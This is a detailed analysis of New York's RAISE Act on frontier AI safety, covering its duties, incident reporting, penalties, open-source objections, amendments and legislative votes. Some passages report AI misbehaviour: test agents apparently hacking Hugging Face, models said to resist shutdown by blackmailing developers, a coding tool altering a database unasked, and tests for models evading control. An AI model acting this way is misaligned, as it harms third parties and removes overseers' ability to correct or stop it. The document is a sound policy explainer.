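The last duty before deployment was to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause prohibited the developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. The two overlapped, but the ban also covered models that no available safeguard could make acceptable. Because deploying a model included using it, the ban arguably required a company to stop using a model it had thought safe but later found to be dangerous.

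The text did not define an unreasonable risk or specify how to measure one. Labenz illustrated the difficulty with a pandemic on the scale of COVID, which might kill 10 million people. If releasing a model carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the expected number of deaths would be 100, the same number that the act used to define a critical harm. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of such an event that precisely. Testers also cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do, because better software around the model might bring out more, so a developer could run every test it knew of and still not know whether the risk was unreasonable.

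When Labenz asked how a company could tell, Bores pointed to the reasonable person standard, an answer he called "totally unsatisfying." Courts use this standard in many kinds of cases to ask what a sensible person would have done in the same position. Bores argued that a more specific rule would soon be out of date, and said he had received about as many requests for more detail as for less. That is a fair defense of the wording, but a developer still has to guess how a court would apply the standard to a new technology.

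The text also did not name anyone to decide in advance whether a model's risk was unreasonable. A developer did not need a license or an official's approval to deploy a model. It made its own judgment, and would have learned whether a court agreed only if the attorney general sued. MultiState described the ban as covering models that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. Those words are not in the June text, so a company that sincerely but carelessly judged its model safe could have broken the law, even though it would have complied under MultiState's reading.

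Bores said the bill largely let companies "grade their own homework", subject to two checks, an outside audit and the reasonableness standard. The legislature removed the audit before the final vote, leaving only the reasonableness standard. Labenz suggested dropping that too and only requiring companies to publish a plan. Bores replied that a company could then write one sentence about building advanced AI and call that its plan. This is why the sponsors kept the standard even though they could not define it precisely.

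### Review and honesty

Once a year the developer had to review its protocol to account for changes in its models' abilities and in industry best practices, and revise it if necessary. If it made material changes, it had to publish the new version and send it to the state.

The reference to best practices meant that a developer could not keep a 2025 plan forever if its competitors had found better methods. The reference gave less protection against the problem that worried Bores most, a race in which every company drops the same safety step, because industry practice would then have declined too. Those companies would still have had to meet the reasonableness standard.

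The text also banned knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in or regarding" the documents the act required. The word "regarding" extended the ban to statements about the protocol in, for example, a blog post or an interview. The ban did not cover honest mistakes, and presumably did not cover permitted redactions.

### Safety incidents

Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the homeland security division. A known case of critical harm always counted. So did four kinds of lesser event, if they happened in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm:

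- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape of a frontier model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Without the evidence condition, the list would have covered many trivial events. Labenz told Bores about a friend whose AI coding tool had modified a project's database in ways he had not intended, and asked whether that would count. Bores said that it might fit the description of autonomous behavior but would not be reportable unless it raised the risk of 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. He also said that a janitor seeing some code because an employee forgot to log out would not be a safety incident, but that a Chinese theft of the code would be.

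Some cases remain hard to judge even with the condition. Labenz recalled that Microsoft had launched its Bing chatbot in India and a few other countries, and he thought it had done so without the approval of a safety board it had set up with OpenAI. Bores said a similar lapse with a more powerful model might count, but probably not if the company had monitored all use of the feature and then switched it off. His answer relies on the company to judge its own lapse, which is a problem when the company doesn't want to report it.

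The reporting duty also covered models that had not been deployed. If someone stole a finished frontier model before its developer had used or released it, the developer still had to report the theft when the evidence condition was met.

The developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Because of the second condition, a company could not wait to complete its investigation before reporting. The report had to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified as a safety incident, and a short, plain description.

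Suppose the June text had been in force in May 2026, and the following happened to a large developer:

1. On the night of Sunday 3 May, someone copies a large file from its servers.
2. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an engineer notices the transfer but cannot tell what was in it.
3. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the logs show that the file held all the weights of a frontier model and that the thief used a stolen password. The company's earlier tests had found that this model, without its safeguards, could help a novice make a pathogen.
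4. At noon on Thursday, outside investigators confirm the theft.

Monday's alert alone probably would not support a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, but Tuesday's logs would, because they show the theft and, together with the test results, a higher risk of critical harm. The report was therefore due by 3 p.m. on Friday 8 May. A company that counted from the investigators' confirmation would have aimed for noon on Sunday and missed the deadline. If the tests had found no dangerous abilities, or if the thief had taken an encrypted file without the key, the company might not have had to report the theft.

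The report could have been very short. It could have given the date as 3 May, explained that the theft of the weights made a biological attack more likely because the thief could remove the safeguards, and described the stolen password and the transfer in a sentence or two. Zvi argued that nobody could call this a distraction from dealing with the emergency, and compared the deadline to the usual one for cybersecurity breaches. His own two-sentence sample probably needed one more sentence, because it explained only that the incident made the company more worried about future unauthorized access, while the bill required a reason connected to critical harm.

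In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for the evaluation group METR, describes the break-in. The June text did not apply to the break-in, but its definition of a safety incident would probably have covered it as autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

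### Penalties

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, by bringing a civil lawsuit. The penalty depended on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. A court could also issue an injunction ordering a company to do something or to stop, or declare what the law required.

The attorney general could seek penalties even if no one had been hurt, because a missing protocol, a late incident report or an inadequate safeguard was a violation by itself. The amount depended on severity, so a minor technical breach should have cost far less than the maximum, but the text gave companies no grace period to correct a mistake. It also did not explain how to count violations. A developer that failed to publish its protocol and later reported an incident late could presumably have owed up to $40 million for the two failures. It is unclear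 whether each further day of delay was another violation.

These sums are small for companies of this size. At the illustrative prices used earlier, training Grok-3 cost about $640 million, so the maximum penalty would have been under 2% of that for a first violation and under 5% for a later one. Labenz pointed out that large companies sometimes pay about $30 million to end a lawsuit. Zvi noted that the penalties did not grow with the damage, even if an incident cost billions. An injunction could have cost a company much more, because a court order to stop deploying its best model would have cut off the revenue from that model.

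The act did not let private individuals sue over violations. It left other laws in place, so someone harmed by a model could still have sued for negligence, and might have used the developer's published protocol as evidence of what the developer knew. The act also guaranteed a developer the right to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm or the violation, though a court could reject that argument.

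### The objection from open-source developers

The AI Alliance thought these duties would fall hardest on companies that publish their models' weights. In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, two days before the vote, it called the obligations "unworkable" and argued that developers would have to assess risks across "an indefinite range of downstream uses" and answer for risks that other people took. The companies that build on an open model control how people use it, so the original developer cannot prevent misuse. The Alliance predicted that the bill would make open-source developers liable for harms they could not stop and would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

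The claim about liability is mostly wrong, because a critical harm was not itself a violation. The state could penalize a developer only for failing in its own duties, such as by deploying a model without appropriate safeguards. CCIA had a stronger case for this complaint a week earlier, when the version of the bill it was commenting on also barred developers from using contracts to shift liability to users, as open-source licenses routinely do. The June text contained no such prohibition.

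Other parts of the bill were less demanding of open developers than the letter suggested. The cybersecurity item covered only models "within the large developer's control", which seems to exclude copies that other people had downloaded. The deadline for reporting an incident started only when the developer learned of it, so a company did not have to monitor everyone who ran its model. The AI Alliance had a stronger objection to the testing item, which did require developers to consider modifications and combinations that strangers might make.

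The prediction of a ban is harder to dismiss. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill was "agnostic" about open and closed models. A company could monitor users on its own platform, limit powerful features to customers whose identity it had checked, or publish the weights, as long as it considered the risk. He asked whether there was any ability, such as producing a powerful bioweapon, that nobody should make freely available. Anyone who answers yes accepts that some models should stay closed, and the remaining question is which ones. Bores also found it odd that companies asked for risk-based regulation but wanted regulators to ignore the risk of open release.

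Labenz largely agreed but said a neutral rule would still make open release harder, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up most ways to control risk. I think he was right. Users might have been able to remove every safeguard from an open model, and if its abilities were dangerous enough, the ban on deployment would then have prohibited its release. For less dangerous models, the text did not prevent open release.

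Bores did not expect the bill to change companies' behavior because, as far as he could tell, no model then available was that dangerous. He said the legislature could amend the law if it began to shut down open-source development. Labenz thought models might be only one or two generations away from giving meaningful help with a bioweapon. He imagined Meta training a new open model in 2026 and being unable to show that the risk was reasonable. Meta would then have to fix the problem, perhaps by removing the model's knowledge of virology, or withhold the weights.

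In August 2025 the sponsors argued more generally that the duties were workable. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, pointed to the decision by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. This is good evidence that large companies could work under safety rules of this general kind. It is a weaker answer to the AI Alliance, whose main complaint was about what happens after a developer has given its model away.

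## How the text changed from March to June 2025, and what replaced it

Some objections to the RAISE Act concerned clauses that were gone by the time of the vote. The sponsors rewrote the bill twice in the 99 days between its introduction and its passage, and most of their changes made it easier on developers. Open States' *A 6453* (2025), a log of the Assembly bill, and Open States' log of the Senate bill give these dates:

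- 5 March: Bores introduced A6453 in the Assembly.
- 27 March: Gounardes introduced S6953 in the Senate.
- 16 May: Bores amended the Assembly bill, which became A6453-A.
- 3 June: Gounardes amended the Senate bill, which became S6953-A.
- 9 June: Both sponsors amended again, producing the two B prints.
- 12 June: Both chambers passed S6953-B.

A6453-A presumably matched S6953-A, since the two original bills had the same wording and so did the two B prints. But the Senate amended its bill 18 days after the Assembly did, so for the second half of May the Senate bill still had the older text.

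The three Senate prints differed most in these respects:

| Provision | Original (27 March) | Print A (3 June) | Print B, the June text (9 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Who received protocols and incident reports | Attorney general | Homeland security division | Both |
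| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocol before training a first frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clauses against shifting liability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests for evading control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing that counted toward cost | Training | Training | Final training run |
| $5 million floor | On one of the developer's models | On one of the developer's models | On each distilled model |
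| Human involvement in a model's crime | "Limited" | "Limited" | "No meaningful" |

### Print A: penalties, recipients and tests

Under the New York State Senate's March print, a first violation could cost a developer up to 5% of everything it had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and a later one up to 15%. Print A set flat caps of $10 million and $30 million, which equal those percentages when the total is $200 million. A developer that had just passed the $100 million threshold would have faced at most $5 million and $15 million under the March print, so print A doubled its exposure. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fell from $50 million to $10 million for a first violation, and from $150 million to $30 million for later ones. Developers that had spent more than $200 million gained from the change, and they would have gained more every year as their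 totals grew.

The March version required each large developer to report its updated compute cost to the attorney general every year, because the state needed that total to calculate percentage penalties. The sponsors removed the reporting duty along with the percentages, so the state would not get a yearly record of how far each company was above the threshold.

The New York State Senate's print A also sent protocols and incident reports to the homeland security division instead of the attorney general. An emergency agency is a sensible place to report a stolen model, but only the attorney general could sue. Under print A, the attorney general could request the documents but would first have had to know they existed. Print B sent the protocols and reports to both offices.

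Some of the changes in print A made the bill stricter for developers. The March list of tests covered misuse, modification, combination with other software and the creation of further models. Print A added tests of whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user and whether running it with more computing power would make it more dangerous. The sponsors deleted an exemption for products whose federal contracts strictly conflicted with the bill's requirements. They also dropped a clause under which federal law would override the bill where the two conflicted, but this changed little because federal law does that anyway.

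The March text excluded using a model for training, development or evaluation from the definition of deployment, but only "as reasonably necessary" for those purposes. Print A dropped that condition, so companies using their own models internally no longer had to show that such use was necessary.

### Print B: narrower definitions

The last rewrite, three days before the vote, was the larger one. Several of its changes look like copyediting and had real effects.

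The earlier prints counted the computing "used in training a model", which might have included failed attempts. Suppose a developer spent $60 million on runs it abandoned and $70 million on the one that worked. The state could have argued under the earlier wording that the model cost $130 million, but under the June text it cost $70 million and was not a frontier model.

The $5 million threshold was in the bill from the start, but it originally applied to developers. To be covered, a developer had to have trained at least one frontier model that cost more than that. Any model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model, however cheap it was, so a large developer that made a dozen small versions of its main model would have needed a protocol and safeguards for each. Applying the threshold to distilled models instead freed large developers from those duties for the cheap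 ones, so established companies also gained from this change.

The sponsors narrowed the definition of critical harm. They removed "creation" from the list of developer activities that could cause it, leaving use, storage and release. They also changed the test for crimes committed by a model from "limited" human intervention to "no meaningful" human intervention. For example, if a person approves a model's choice of targets once and then leaves it to break into them, the intervention is limited, but a developer could argue that the approval was meaningful.

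The third change concerned harm inflicted by someone else. In March and in print A, such harm counted if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". The June text replaced this with the three conditions described earlier, including that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Suppose a developer uses the best safeguards available, but an attacker gets past them by a method nobody had thought of, and the model saves the attacker months of work on a nerve agent. The earlier wording covers the attack because the model made it much easier. The June text is fairer to the developer because it probably does not cover an attack that no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

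The New York State Senate's print B added one kind of reportable safety incident, a critical harm that had already happened. The earlier prints listed only warning signs, such as a theft or a failed control.

It also cut the required contents of a safety and security protocol from seven items to five, partly by merging the two items on testing. The more serious loss was an item requiring the protocol to be specific enough for the developer "or a third party" to check easily whether the developer had followed it. The sponsors replaced it with a requirement that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act, which explains the out-of-place mention of a third party in the June text. Because a vague plan is hard to violate, the original requirement would have been useful to the attorney general even without an audit.

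### The audit

The first two prints required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting when the act took effect or 90 days after the developer qualified, whichever was later. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and written a report on the developer's compliance, any violations and its internal controls. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy.

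MultiState reported that this requirement had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness. Both are hard to assess. The memo behind Bores's figure of one full-time employee appears to have come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the bill, which would make the figure an outsider's estimate rather than a developer's. The concern about effectiveness is stronger. The prints required auditors to follow "best practices" without naming any, and to audit compliance with a section whose central terms were "appropriate" and "unreasonable". An auditor could easily have confirmed that a protocol existed and that the developer had published it, but would have found it as hard as anyone else to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate.

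In the week after the vote, however, California's working group on frontier AI called for third-party assessment in its final report. In a passage MultiState quoted, the group wrote that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" if commercial incentives are to serve the public. The risk assessment it recommended is broader than the compliance audit New York had dropped, so the report does not show that the audit would have worked. It does count against leaving companies to assess themselves, as the June text largely did.

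The deletion confused people. The Assembly's press release still described a third-party review of safety plans, although the bill no longer required one. Gounardes's release on the Senate vote described only a requirement to develop a safety plan.

### Whistleblowers

The deleted employee section barred a large developer and its contractors from retaliating against workers who warned the company or the attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial risk" of critical harm, even if the company was complying with the law. It also protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A worker could ask a court for an injunction and be awarded a penalty of up to $10,000. The company had to post a notice of these rights where employees would see it.

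Bores told MultiState that "most (if not all)" of the conduct was already covered by state labor law. He was largely right. New York already bars retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and someone who learned that a model could help build a pathogen would have a good case. But an unpaid adviser may not count as an employee under the general law, and a risk can be unreasonable before anyone can show it is specific. For example, an engineer may think the company has skipped an important test without knowing what the test would have found. The deleted section would have protected that engineer more clearly, and the posted notice would have told employees they could go to the attorney general.

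### Duties before training, and liability

Under the earlier prints, a company that would become a large developer by finishing a model it planned to train had to put a protocol in place before training began. The protocol could omit the testing items, since there was no model to test yet, but it had to include the cybersecurity plan. The March print required the company to publish this protocol, while print A required only sending it to the homeland security division.

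Without this rule, a company training its first frontier model had no duties under the act until it was ready to deploy. If someone stole the partly trained weights, the company would not have had to report the theft, because the reporting duty applied only to large developers. The rule was the part of the bill most likely to apply to a fast-growing startup, so removing it strengthened the sponsors' claim that the bill would not affect startups. The bill's title still referred to the "training and use" of frontier models.

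Two liability clauses were also removed. One voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its users in return for access to its products. The other required courts to look past a company's legal structure if it had set up affiliates to avoid paying. This guarded against a company placing its models in a subsidiary with no money, which matters less when the largest penalty is $30 million than when it is 15% of several billion. Print B instead added an explicit right for developers to argue that someone else was responsible. It also tied penalties to the severity of the violation and ruled out private lawsuits under the act.

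Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), the notice for a radio interview with Bores twelve days after the vote, described the bill as "curtailed during the amendment process". That is accurate, but the sponsors kept the strictest duty in the March print, the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The votes and the debate

The bill gained sponsors as it shrank. The Senate's March print listed only Gounardes, while its print B listed 13 senators, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly's print B listed 41 Assembly members.

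The Senate passed the bill 58–1, with Democrats voting 37–1 and Republicans 21–0. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only vote against it and gave no reason. The Assembly passed it 119–22. All 95 Democrats who voted were in favor, and Republicans split 24–22.

The Senate did not debate the RAISE Act. A senator who wants to question a bill's sponsor asks to lay the bill aside, and the Senate returns to it later. The transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), shows that nobody did this when the clerk reached the RAISE Act, Calendar 1889. The Senate did debate AI later in the same session, when Mark Walczyk, a Republican, questioned Gounardes at length about another of his AI bills, on labeling synthetic images, and asked what it would cost small businesses.

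Gounardes was the only senator who spoke on the bill, in a short explanation of his vote. He said it had nothing to do with ordinary chatbots and would be the first law in the country to require safety plans of this kind. He also cited a recent newspaper article by the head of Anthropic, which according to Gounardes called for government to require safety plans, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". Gounardes said the RAISE Act was doing that. The June text required safety plans but had no shutdown requirement. He described the plans as covering the "creation" of models, though three days earlier he and Bores had removed the requirement to have a plan before training. He said the technology was already "fully capable" of helping to create chemical and biological weapons, whereas Bores had said on the podcast that, as far as he could tell, no available model was dangerous enough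 for the bill to block.

The Assembly questioned Bores for about 90 minutes. Jake Blumencranz, a Republican, asked about a hypothetical model that brought down a plane with 87 people aboard, which would fall short of the 100 casualties needed for a critical harm. Bores replied that existing law dealt with liability after the event, and that the number marked the extreme cases developers had to plan for. When Blumencranz suggested that the number was a little arbitrary, Bores said that "any time you choose any number, right, you're making a choice." Bores didn't mention that the crash would probably have been a reportable safety incident anyway, because if a model autonomously caused 87 deaths, that would be good evidence that it could cause 100.

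Some members asked questions far from the bill's subject. Brian Maher asked whether a company could face penalties for sorting a spreadsheet by surname, since that might disadvantage an ethnic group. Bores answered that a spreadsheet was neither AI nor a frontier model, and that the bill had no discrimination clause. Lester Chang said he could see AI being used in marketing, fashion and animation, and for fraud, "but I don't see deaths." Whether AI could cause deaths was the real disagreement, and Bores answered by pointing to bioterrorism. He told another member that models had sometimes resisted being shut down, to the point of blackmailing their developers. When Daniel Norber asked whether existing federal agencies could handle the problem, Bores called it a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies."

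Opponents also complained that the legislature had rushed the bill through without a public hearing. Supporters replied that the bill had been public for months and had followed the normal procedure, and that New York bills do not usually get hearings. They were right about the bill as a whole. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee had it for almost three months before approving it on 29 May, and trade groups had time to write detailed letters opposing earlier versions.

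There was little time to review the final text. Print B was three days old when the chambers voted, about the shortest wait that the state constitution normally allows, and the Senate took the bill from its technology committee and passed it on the same day. The Assembly's committee had approved an earlier version, print A, in May, which presumably still had the audit requirement and whistleblower protections. The late changes mostly gave industry what it had asked for, so supporters of those provisions had the best reason to object to the hurry.

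### What replaced the June text

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The June text was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026, so it was briefly in force only if she signed the chapter amendment, A9449, after that date. The amendment kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million spending test with one based on revenue, and its main duties fall on developers that take in more than $500 million a year. Those duties don't apply to a company with huge training runs but no sales, which the June text could have covered. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, kept the damage figure at $1 billion, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reports are still due within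 72 hours, compared with 15 days under the law California passed in 2025. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce them, write rules, charge developers fees to cover its costs, and publish a yearly report on AI safety.
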